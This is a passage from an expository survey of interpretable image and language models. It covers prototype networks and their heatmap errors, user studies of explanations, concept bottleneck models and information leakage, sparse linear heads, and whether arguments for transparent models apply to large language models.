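The explanation also has to show where in the photograph a match occurred. ProtoPNet stretches its 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the image and draws a rectangle around the highest values. This assumes that each cell describes only the region beneath it. But in a deep network, a cell's numbers can depend on much or all of the image, because every layer mixes in information from neighbouring cells. Sacha, Jura and colleagues call the resulting error "spatial explanation misalignment" in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023).

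In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested prototype heatmaps by masking the highlighted pixels and recording how far the similarity score fell, much like the masking test for B-cos models. They masked up to 2% of each image in small steps, choosing pixels with either the standard stretching method or prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which traces the similarity score back through the backbone. *This looks more like that* (2021) had introduced PRP to correct ProtoPNet's imprecise heatmaps.

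They also tested ProtoTree, which replaces ProtoPNet's weighted sum with a decision tree that checks for one prototype at each branch. On bird photographs, masking the pixels that the standard method highlighted left ProtoTree's similarity at 98% of its original value, averaged over the steps, so those pixels contributed almost nothing to the match. With PRP, the figure was about 77%. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the figures were 39% with the standard method and 31% with PRP. This difference is much smaller, probably because ProtoPNet's images were cropped, so almost any rectangle would fall on the bird.

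These errors can make a model look worse than it is, and an auditor could reject it for a fault it doesn't have. Judging by the standard method's rectangles, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to show background instead of a bird, but by PRP only 0.5% did.

PRP is itself a post-hoc method. ProtoPNet's sum is exact, but finding which pixels produced a term in it requires the kind of tool the design was supposed to make unnecessary. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) instead calculates how much of the image each cell can depend on and limits that region through the choice of backbone. This makes the location meaningful by construction, but accuracy suffers if the region is too small.

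### What people make of the explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first user studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They recruited 950 people online for 19 studies of 50 people each, and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. For comparison, they included GradCAM, a post-hoc heatmap method for ordinary networks.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%, so its explanations hardly helped people catch mistakes. GradCAM was about as unhelpful, with 72.4% and 67.2%.

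In the main task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the right one. When the model's own prediction was correct, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with GradCAM. Guessing would give 25%. GradCAM's higher score is awkward for the case against post-hoc explanation. However, when the model's prediction was wrong, people with GradCAM did no better than guessing (26.4%), and Kim and colleagues report no such figure for the prototype models.

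Participants also rated how similar each image region was to its prototype. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlations were not statistically significant, but the reported p-values suggest that the test compared only ten points, so it could easily have missed a real relationship. The evidence that human and computed similarity differ is therefore much stronger for ProtoTree.

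*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people to rate a vague quality on a fine scale, which produces unreliable ratings, and that it hides the similarity scores the model adds up. The second objection is only partly fair. Kim and colleagues simplified the display after pilot studies because a full ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with source images, heatmaps, scores and weights. If participants had seen the scores, they could also have picked the species with the highest total without looking at the patches.

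Across all the studies, people said they would give up explanations only for a more accurate model. The accuracy gain they required averaged 6.2% in low-risk settings and 10.9% in high-risk ones. They valued the explanations even though these often failed to reveal a wrong prediction.

### Saying what the similarity consists of

Even when a match is in the right place, the viewer can't tell whether colour, shape or texture produced it. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents a method for adding this information after training. According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, the method changes an image's hue, shape, texture, saturation or contrast and records how much each prototype's similarity falls. The explanation can then include, for example, that only hue mattered. But the method tests only these properties, so it would have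 missed the JPEG compression.

*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates each prototype with several training patches instead of one. If the patches share only a shade of blue, viewers can infer that the blue matters. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of the original designs. Viewers still have to guess the common property, but they have more examples to go on.

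### Expert annotations on mammograms

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, including Rudin, adapted ProtoPNet to breast cancer screening in *IAIA-BL* (2021). They first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on mammograms. It did well on validation images, but its heatmaps highlighted regions with no medical relevance. These explanations alerted the researchers to a problem that the accuracy figures did not show.

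The dataset had 1,136 images from 484 patients. For 30 of the images, a radiologist marked the part of the lesion's edge that mattered. During training, the researchers penalized any prototype that responded outside the marked area or to a lesion of a different type. They also averaged each prototype's best few matches instead of using only the best one, which improved performance considerably.

Barnett and colleagues' model first classifies the edge of a lesion, for example as clearly defined, fuzzy or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards), and then uses the resulting scores to predict cancer. They report that it classifies edges no less accurately than a black box trained on the same data.

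This closes more of the gap than a better heatmap could, because radiologists already use these edge types, and one who sees a smooth edge where the model predicts spikes has a reason to overrule it. But the annotations control where a prototype responds, not which property it responds to. The penalty also relies on the stretched similarity grid, and a cell inside the marked area can still carry information from outside it.

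### PIP-Net

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) attribute the similarity problem to the way earlier models learn prototypes. ProtoPNet's training pulls images of the same class towards the same prototypes, even when the images share no visible part. If a class consists of drawings that contain either a sun or a dog, the network could reduce its loss by giving suns and dogs nearly the same list of numbers and using one prototype for both.

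PIP-Net learns its prototypes before it sees any class labels. The software makes two altered versions of each image, using changes that people would regard as unimportant, and trains the backbone to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. Each patch has a list of shares, one per prototype, that add up to 1. If $z'$ and $z''$ are the lists for the two versions, the loss for that patch is

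$$-\log\,(z' \cdot z'').$$

With two prototypes, shares of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give $-\log 0.74 \approx 0.30$. The loss is 0 only if both versions belong entirely to the same prototype. The network could reach 0 by assigning every patch in every image to one prototype, so a second term requires each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of images.

A linear head then learns which prototypes count towards which class. Its weights can't be negative, and in the most compact models more than 99% of them are zero. If a photograph contains none of the relevant parts, every class scores close to zero and the model can return no prediction. ProtoPNet always returns one because it converts its class scores into probabilities.

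Nauta and colleagues find that PIP-Net's prototypes correlate with labelled object parts. The training teaches the backbone to ignore the particular changes that the researchers chose, much as random compression did in the JPEG experiment, but it doesn't prevent two different-looking things from sharing a prototype. Their claim that PIP-Net closes the gap between computed and visible similarity therefore goes too far. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that people using PIP-Net often come across prototypes that mix several concepts, and proposes a method that lets users split them.

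### Prototypes on general-purpose image models

Recent designs mostly start from large image models that other groups have trained for general use. *DINO-QPM* (2026), for example, leaves such a model, DINOv2, unchanged and learns a small set of localized parts from its features. This avoids retraining the large model, but the meaning of each part then depends entirely on features that the designers of the interpretable layer did not shape.

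The parts can look quite consistent. In *Tell me why* (2025), people examined 50 samples for each of 77 prototypes, and the researchers calculated the share of each prototype's samples that fell into the most common category. All of one prototype's samples showed a bird's breast, and 82% of another's showed a human. But this measures whether people can name what the samples have in common, and the model could be responding to something else that breasts share, such as a patch of pale feathers. The researchers call for a study like HIVE before anyone draws conclusions about clinical use.

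In a harder test, people predict what a prototype will match in an image they haven't seen. *DisParQ* (2026) uses this test with 120 participants, who look at a prototype and choose which of four marked regions in a new image the model matched to it. Someone who had misunderstood the prototype would tend to choose the wrong region, whereas a naming task might never reveal the misunderstanding.

Other researchers extract prototypes from a trained classifier. According to *OPAL* (2026), a method called EPIC rearranges the last layer's features with a reversible transformation, so the predictions stay exactly the same and no accuracy is lost. Viewers still have to judge by eye what the matching patches have in common.

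The misplaced rectangles also remain a problem. Many newer backbones are vision transformers, in which every patch can draw on information from every other patch. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) points out that prototype models built on them still read the evidence for a part from that part's location, on the assumption that it came from there. A bird's "wing" score could then depend partly on its head or on the branch under it.

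## Concept bottlenecks and readable last layers

A concept bottleneck model uses concepts that people name in advance, such as "bone spur" or "brown wings", whereas a prototype network leaves people to guess what two matching patches have in common. People choose the list of concepts and label the training images with them. The network must first predict these concepts, then base its final prediction only on the predicted values.

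Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. If $x$ is the image, the backbone $g$ produces one value per concept, and the head $f$ turns those values into the prediction:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested the design on two tasks. In one, the model graded arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the other, it identified the 200 bird species of the CUB dataset from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird model scored each species with a weighted sum of the attributes. The knee model combined its concepts with a small three-layer neural network, so a radiologist could see the ten inputs but couldn't easily read how the network combined them.

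### Three ways to train

The backbone and head can learn separately or together:

- In *independent* training, the backbone learns to predict the concepts, and the head learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The head sees predicted values only once the model is in use.
- In *sequential* training, the backbone learns the same way, but the head then learns from the backbone's predictions.
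- In *joint* training, both learn at once by minimizing the error in the answer plus $\lambda$ times the error in the concepts.

A small $\lambda$ lets the backbone predict the concepts less accurately if that improves the answer. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for knees and 0.01 for birds. The table shows their results on test images. The knee error is a root mean square error in grades.

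| Training | Knee error | Bird species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concepts, so for the last column the researchers trained linear models afterwards to predict the attributes from its activations. These made almost three times as many mistakes as the bottleneck models, which suggests that training a network on the concepts one cares about works better than looking for them later.

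The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays. Radiologists use the same ten features to assign the grade, so the list leaves out little that matters. On birds, Koh and colleagues call the accuracy comparable, but the models trained independently or sequentially made over a third more errors than the ordinary network. Joint training removed most of that gap, but the reasons for the improvement turned out to be a problem.

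### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can set that concept to "absent", and the head recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted knee concepts with their true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also improved the bird models, though a large improvement required several of them.

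The corrections in this experiment came from the dataset's labels, and no radiologist took part. Koh and colleagues say that more careful human studies are needed to show whether a doctor and a model do better together. For birds, they also gave every member of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so the corrections did not account for variation within a species or for mistakes people make when judging attributes.

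Independent training benefited most from corrections because its head had learned from true concept values. By contrast, a joint knee model with $\lambda$ at only 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true concepts. Its head had evidently learned to use the "bone spur" value as a signal of something other than whether a bone spur was present.

### How 0.73 can name a species

Leakage is information that passes through a concept's value but isn't part of the concept's stated meaning. Suppose two sparrow species, A and B, both have brown wings, so the true value of "brown wings" is 1 for both. A jointly trained backbone could learn to output 0.73 for photographs of A and 0.70 for photographs of B. A person would read both values the same way, as "probably brown wings". The head could calculate

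$$P(\text{species A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-200\,(c\,-\,0.715)}},$$

which is 95% when $c$ is 0.73 and 5% when it is 0.70. The explanation would credit the brown wings, although brown wings cannot distinguish the two species.

Joint training rewards this because outputting 0.70 instead of 0.73 raises the concept loss for species B by only 0.04 but lowers the species prediction loss from 0.69, the value for a coin flip, to 0.05.

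Suppose a birdwatcher sees in a photograph of B that the wings are definitely brown and sets the concept to 1. The head then assigns A a probability close to 1, so her accurate input changes a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Testing the concept predictions wouldn't reveal the problem, because 0.73 and 0.70 both count as a correct "yes". *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) similarly finds that leakage harms the use of concepts far more than their detection. It proposes penalizing the information that concept values carry about the image, and reports less leakage and higher accuracy with this penalty.

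### Evidence of leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found leakage by training knee models with only one of the ten concepts at a time. For the last concept on their list, a head that received the true value had an error of 0.80, and an independently trained model had 0.79. The jointly trained model had 0.44, almost as good as its 0.42 with all ten concepts. A single knee feature can't predict the grade that well, so most of the information must have leaked through that concept's value.

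Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps to see which parts of the image the bird concepts depended on. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This evidence is weaker because saliency maps have faults too, and they suspect that existing methods may not suit concept models.

The labels may explain part of this result. If every photograph of a crow has the label "black wings", even when the wings are hidden, any feature that identifies a crow will predict black wings. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that when all chest X-rays in a class had the same concept labels, the saliency maps for all concepts looked very similar. With separate labels for each image, the models used different parts of the image for different concepts.

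Leakage can occur even in sequential training, where the backbone is trained without labels for the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true answer to both concepts was always no, and a model that used the true answers could only guess. The sequential model was right 69% of the time.

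It could do this because a concept's value depends on how far an image is from the boundary between fours and other digits. A 9 might look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might get a slightly higher value. The head can use those differences even though nobody trained the backbone to provide them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries leaked in the same way, and that leakage grew with the number of concepts.

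A doctor who saw that "increased tremor" strongly predicted Parkinson's disease in such a model therefore couldn't conclude that the two occur together in the data, because the prediction might rely on other information in the concept's value.

### Hard concepts

The most direct remedy is to pass only a yes or a no to the head. In the sparrow example, both species then get a 1, so the head cannot distinguish them. This accurately reflects the concept list, which contains nothing that separates the two species.

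Hard concepts, which take only yes-or-no values, reduce accuracy. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that a hard model identified bird species correctly 79.5% of the time, against 82.7% for the best jointly trained model with soft values. They attribute some of the loss to the backbone predicting each concept separately, which prevents it from learning, for example, that no animal has both fur and scales. Their improved version predicts each concept using the ones already predicted. It reached 81.7% but took about five times as long to train.

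The improved version also got all 112 attributes right for 81.4% of photographs, compared with 47.9% for the joint model. This doesn't show that it detects wings and beaks correctly, because all birds of a species have the same labels in this dataset, so a network could identify the species first and then output that species' attributes. The nearly equal figures of 81.4% and 81.7% are what one would expect from such a network.

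Hard concepts, which take only yes-or-no values, can leak information too. Twenty of them can form about a million patterns, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts carried more information about handwritten digits than they had expected.

### Side channels for missing concepts

If the concept list lacks something the task requires, a model without leakage cannot be accurate. A side channel addresses this openly by giving the head extra, unnamed values. Havasi and colleagues added up to 100 such yes-or-no values to a hard model for birds. With only part of the concept list, the extended model matched the accuracy of the leaky joint model. On hospital records, training a hard model with a side channel took about 19 times as long as training a soft model.

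They also propose a completeness score, which measures how much the named concepts contribute:

$$C = \frac{I(y;\,c)}{I(y;\,c, x)}.$$

The numerator is the information that the concepts $c$ carry about the answer $y$, and the denominator is the information about $y$ that the concepts and the image carry together. If $C$ is 1, the image adds no information beyond the concepts. If $C$ is 0.6, the named concepts supply 60% of the available information, and an explanation that lists only those concepts omits the other 40%. When a full explanation is required, the model can average out the side channel and predict from the named concepts alone.

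Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel would make corrections useless. If the unnamed values also encode the wing colour, changing "brown wings" corrects only one of two copies. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections still worked in their models. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) shows that some other leaky designs barely respond to corrections when the concept list is incomplete.

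His remedy is an extra training term that penalizes wrong answers when all the named concepts have their true values. On a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts, a model with this term and 500 unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without a side channel. It predicted the concepts almost equally well and improved when it received corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this benign leakage, because the extra information stays separate from the values that a correction changes.

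He argues that it's unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species in its head belonged to the same concepts as in the model without leakage. Two training runs of the model without leakage shared 4.5, so the difference is small. But the five largest weights can leave out a lot when there are 500 other, unnamed values. For at least a quarter of the photographs, the leaky model was right and the model without leakage was wrong, and most of that gain presumably came from the unnamed values. Listing concepts such as brown wings and a short beak would explain little about the leaky model's predictions for those photographs.

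Another of his experiments shows that corrections can work even when a concept's value does not reliably indicate whether the concept is present. He trained a network with the extra term but without rewarding it for predicting the concepts. The network responded to corrections, although its units distinguished images with a concept from those without it only moderately well (an average AUC of 0.81).

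A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage by comparing how much the predicted concepts reveal about the answer with how much their true values reveal. A design called ECBM scored almost zero only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

### Sparse heads on ordinary networks

Concept bottlenecks need people to label every concept in the training data. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) instead keeps the features a network has already learned and simplifies only its last layer. In a standard classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs, this layer scores each of 1,000 classes with a weighted sum of 2,048 features. Wong and colleagues retrained the layer with a penalty on the size of the weights, which set most of them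 to zero. Each class then used only about 20 to 30 features, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

Listing the largest weights of the original head would have been misleading. Keeping only the ten largest per class reduced accuracy to 58.5%, and the remaining features alone did nearly as well, at 55.2%. With the sparse head, the top ten alone reached 69.8% and the rest only 10.8%.

The features still had no names, so the researchers used LIME and images generated to activate each feature strongly to show people what it responded to. Paid annotators saw these visualizations for five features of an unnamed class, along with the features' weights, and had to choose which of three photographs the model would match most strongly to that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse head and 36% with the original one, compared with 33% for guessing.

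A sparse head also exposed a fault in a language model that classified comments as toxic. An earlier version had treated words for religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity, and its developers had retrained it to remove this bias. Using the sparse head, Wong and colleagues found that the retrained model had learned the opposite bias, so these words now counted strongly against toxicity. To test this, they added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments. This changed the prediction to "non-toxic" 74% of the time with the sparse head and 62% of the time with the original dense head.

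### Concepts taken from the network

Newer methods try to combine the two approaches, with features that the network has learned and names that people can read. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, a project of MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, build such a model in four steps:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on a finished image classifier. This auxiliary network rewrites the classifier's activations as a few active features from a large learned list.
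2. For each feature, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and ask for a short name.
3. GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 images per concept, according to whether the named thing is present.
4. They train a new layer to predict those labels from the classifier's activations, and a sparse linear head to predict the class from the concepts.

They could have skipped steps 3 and 4 and used the autoencoder's features directly, but a feature's name is only a hypothesis about what the feature does. The new layer learns to match the name, at least as GPT-4.1 applies it.

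The researchers adjust the head until predictions need an average of five concepts over all images and classes. VietNamNet, citing MIT News, reported this as a maximum of five for each prediction. To get the number for a prediction, the researchers count how many concepts supply 95% of the total contribution to a class score, ignoring signs. If the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three add up to 90% and the first four to 96%, so the count is four. A single prediction can need more than five concepts, and the last 5% of the contribution can still decide a close case.

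The table compares accuracy at that setting with the original classifier and the best earlier concept model that the researchers tested.

| Images | Original classifier | Concepts from the network | Best earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new method beat the earlier designs clearly, but on skin lesions it still made about a third more errors than the original classifier.

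De Santis and colleagues also tested whether the concepts' names mattered by replacing them with random words. With random words, one earlier design came close to the original classifier's accuracy using only one or two per prediction. It had labelled each concept only on images of certain classes, so a random word used only on images of cardinals became another name for "cardinal". In the new method, real concepts did better than random words when each prediction used about three to five, but the advantage mostly disappeared at ten or more. Limiting the number of concepts therefore reduces leakage but, as De Santis and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't eliminate it.

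### The relocation argument

If a model's head is readable, a statement such as "the bone spur raised the score by 1.2" is faithful to that last step. But calling the feature "bone spur" is a claim about what the backbone computes, and the backbone is still a dense network. To support the claim, someone has to study the trained backbone from outside, with labelled test images, saliency maps or altered photographs. A readable head therefore moves the need for post-hoc study from the prediction to the features. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the final layer is interpretable "but the concept prediction remains a black-box".

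A readable head alone may explain very little. Suppose the features are the 1,000 class scores of an ordinary image classifier, and the head picks the highest. Anyone could follow that head, but it would not explain how the classifier computed the scores.

Concept names can also become inaccurate when conditions change. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species had its own type of scenery during training, then changed which scenery went with which species for the test. The bottleneck models got about 7% of attributes wrong, roughly twice as many as on the original photographs, probably because some attribute predictions had come to depend on the scenery. They still identified species more accurately than an ordinary network, with an error rate of about 48% compared with 63%.

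The argument also applies beyond neural networks. The 2HELPS2B seizure score relies on a specialist's unexplained judgments. Doctors can still use it because a second specialist can look at the same recording and disagree. People must be able to check a feature, even if they don't understand the process that produced it.

A radiologist can check the concepts in some bottleneck models without knowing how the backbone works. Suppose a knee model passes ten yes-or-no concepts to a readable head and has no side channel. She can check all ten against the X-ray, and if they are right, nothing else about the image can have affected the grade. This answers the relocation argument for that patient, but only if the concepts don't leak other information. With soft values, she could confirm the bone spur but not whether its value should be 0.73 or 0.70, and that difference can carry other information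 about the image.

Checking every predicted concept also means doing much of the model's work, though most of the errors come from predicting the concepts. In Margeloiu and colleagues' tests, the error on the knee task was 0.16 when the head received the true values of all ten concepts and 0.44 when it received predicted values.

Nobody would check ten concepts on every X-ray, so a more realistic defence is that a partial check is still useful. Correcting two concepts lowered the error on knee X-rays by about a quarter. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with a side channel can at least partly explain its predictions, and that when the concept list is incomplete, a model without a side channel explains no more and is much less accurate. This is a good reason to prefer his model for identifying birds. In a hospital, the model would be safe only if the staff knew how much of each prediction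 came from unnamed values, because otherwise they could mistake a partial explanation for a complete one.

A small set of features also makes an audit feasible. The toxicity model's auditors used LIME to interpret its features, so that step was as fallible as any post-hoc explanation. But it led them to a specific suspicion, which they could test by adding one word and rerunning the model. If the last layer had used thousands of features, they might never have thought to try that word.

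Both defences require concepts that people can observe. De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" among the concepts that language models had proposed for photographs of skin lesions. A bottleneck model trained on that list would output a value for warmth, but a dermatologist could not correct that value by looking at the photograph.

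## Which premises fail for raw inputs and general-purpose models

Rudin's argument for transparent models relies on five premises that usually hold for structured data: the inputs are meaningful, the model has one defined task, a readable model is about as accurate as a black box, the readable model is small, and an expert in the field can say what "readable" should mean there. Some of these premises fail for images, and all five fail for general-purpose language models, which respond to whatever text a user gives them.

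| Premise | Image classifiers | General-purpose language models |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs have a meaning | No | Only partly |
| One defined task | Usually | No |
| Rough tie in accuracy | Within a few points | No known rival to the best models |
| Small enough to read | Only the head | No |
| An expert can define "readable" | In some fields | Nobody has so far |

### Pixels and tokens

A sparse loan model uses a few columns and ignores the rest, but restricting an image model to a few pixels makes no sense. If a bird sits slightly further to the left in a photograph, nearly every pixel around it changes even though the species is the same. A network therefore has to learn features that respond to a beak wherever it appears, and people then have to find out what those features are.

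Language models read tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common program splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The last two fragments mean nothing alone. Whole words have meanings, so a list of words can fairly explain a simple prediction, such as whether a beer review praises the smell. But the meaning of a word like "bat" depends on whether "baseball" came earlier.

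There are too many phrases to give each one its own column. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, point out that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{12}$ three-word phrases. In one set of financial news sentences, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data occurred only once, too rarely for a model to learn a reliable weight for each. A model that handles language well therefore has to learn its features as well as their weights.

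### No single outcome to predict

Most image classifiers still have one task, such as deciding whether a lesion is cancerous. Language models once did too. Keller and Eisenmann describe how researchers used to train a separate model for each task, such as translation, on examples that people had labelled. Researchers now train one model to predict the next token in huge amounts of text, and that model can handle a vast range of tasks.

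This makes it hard to say which models are equally good, and Rudin's explanation of why accurate simple models exist depends on there being many equally good models. Models with similar average error in predicting the next token, or similar average scores on a set of tests, can differ greatly on a particular task.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) provides an example in Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters developed at the company Guide Labs. At one stage, the developers continued training the same model in two ways that differed only in how much of each text they hid for the model to fill in. The two versions averaged 37.6% and 35.9% on seven tests, so both would count as good with a margin of two points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they scored 41.6% and 28.0%, where guessing would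 give 25%. On school maths problems, the version with the lower average scored higher, 35.5% against 32.8%. The better choice therefore depends on whether someone wants a maths tutor or a reference work.

Rudin's argument from noise is also weaker here. She says in an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), that data on loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support complicated models. Text is noisy too, since most sentences could continue in several ways. But noise limits a model's complexity less when there are more data, and Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Many questions people ask a language model also have a definite answer, which a model with more knowledge is more likely to get right.

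### No transparent rival at the frontier

For images, prototype networks and concept models are usually a few percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary networks. A hospital can choose whether to accept that loss in exchange for interpretability.

For general-purpose language models, nobody has shown that a transparent model performs nearly as well as the strongest systems. Steerling-8B, which passes its predictions through a layer of concepts, is among the more ambitious attempts. It averaged 51.6% on seven tests, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B scoring below it. Madsen and colleagues describe it as within about 10% of the others' average, or about six percentage points. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so part of the gap may come from that difference rather than from Steerling-8B's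 design.

All these models are far less capable than frontier models. Steerling-8B solved 44.4% of the school maths problems, whereas Keller and Eisenmann note that language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The best evidence that a stronger readable model is possible comes from smaller experiments at Guide Labs. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computation, and found that the layer reduced performance only slightly and that the loss didn't grow with more computation. If this held at larger scales, a frontier model with such a layer would lose little performance. But Guide Labs has an interest in that conclusion, and the prediction goes well beyond the models it trained. Gao and colleagues report that researchers have tested most other readable designs only at small or moderate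 scale.

Matching a black-box model's accuracy would also not show that Steerling-8B is transparent. Its concept layer holds 4% of its parameters, and the large network that produces the concept values is still opaque.

### Two hundred and fifty years of reading

A person who read one parameter per second, day and night, would need

$$\frac{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}{60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 254 \text{ years}$$

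to read a model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion, would take about 5,500 years. Even an image network with 25 million would take more than nine months.

Working through a calculation by hand would be slower than reading. For each token, a dense model multiplies nearly every weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion steps. At one step per second, a person would need about 500 years to compute a single token.

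These figures show that nobody can read the weights one by one, but the model could still have a short description. Nobody has to read the thousands of small trees in an explainable boosting machine, for example, because its graphs contain the same information. If researchers could summarize a language model the same way, the number of weights would hardly matter.

### Long however it is organized

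A deeper reason to doubt that a short summary could be complete is that a model can learn many facts that follow no pattern. Suppose a model correctly answers $N$ unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given town has a railway station. There are $2^N$ possible sets of answers, so a description from which a reader could recover every answer needs at least $N$ bits. A rule can shorten the description only where the answers follow a pattern, as they do in long division but not in the birth years of painters.

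Suppose a model has learned ten million unrelated facts, and researchers write each one as a plain sentence that takes five seconds to read. Reading them all without a break would take about 19 months. That is far less than 250 years, but nobody could keep them all in mind.

A person therefore can't work through a complete account of such a model in reasonable time, so the account can't be simulatable. It could still be decomposable, with a stated meaning for each part. A reader can find an encyclopedia entry, understand it and correct a mistake in it without knowing the whole encyclopedia. Similarly, a bank can justify refusing a loan with a single line of a model that has hundreds.

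Even one answer from a decomposable language model could take a person hours to check. In Steerling-8B, at most 160 concepts contribute to the score of each possible token, and up to 128 of them come from a list the model learned without human labels. At five seconds per concept, checking a single token would take up to about 13 minutes, and checking an answer of 100 tokens up to about 22 hours. Software could show only the largest contributions, but then the reader would have to trust that the rest don't matter.

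Decomposability also helps less with questions about everything a model might do. Checking an approval by a 300-line loan model means going through every line. Similarly, confirming that a language model never recommends a dangerous drug dose would mean considering every part that could contribute to such an answer. Describing each part separately isn't enough, because parts of a network can combine in ways those descriptions don't reveal.

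Dense models aren't decomposable into their units either. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of the units in GPT-2, a much smaller model. The descriptions matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 units well (a correlation of at least 0.8) but failed for the vast majority, partly because many units respond to several unrelated things.

### Who decides what "readable" means?

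For images, Rudin suggests starting from how experts explain a classification to each other. A birdwatcher points to the head or throat and compares it with a typical example, and Rudin and her colleagues designed their prototype networks to imitate this. Radiologists can also say which features of a lesion's edge matter. These models may not match the experts' reasoning, but the experts can at least describe what a match would look like.

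If a model drafts contracts in one conversation and debugs software in the next, no single expert can say how the whole system should be explained. A lawyer and a programmer would want different explanations.

Rudin says much the same. Her slides from a 2023 talk, which Duke University hosts, list explanations for generative AI and interpretability for language processing among the field's open challenges. In an interview with the magazine Gulan (2026), she calls language the toughest frontier and compares how language models handle information to blending it into a smoothie. She told AIhub in August 2026 that researchers can't yet build an interpretable large language model because they haven't worked out what interpretability would mean for one. Her group's work on generative models includes AI-generated music, which she wants to make interpretable so that composers can work with it.

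This limits the scope of her thesis, but she hasn't changed her mind about loans or criminal risk. In the AIhub interview, she also accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little or where a person can check and correct the output. Her example is software that outlines organs in medical images, since a doctor can see a wrong outline and redraw it.

Many uses of language models meet her second condition. A programmer can test the code that a model writes, and a bilingual editor can compare a translation with the original. A summary of a patient's 300-page medical file is harder to check, because the doctor would have to read the file to notice that something important is missing.

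### The burden of proof in narrow decisions

The demand for faithful explanations doesn't depend on any of the five premises. When a company tells a user why its chatbot gave an answer, the explanation is faithful only if it describes the model's computation, however large the model is.

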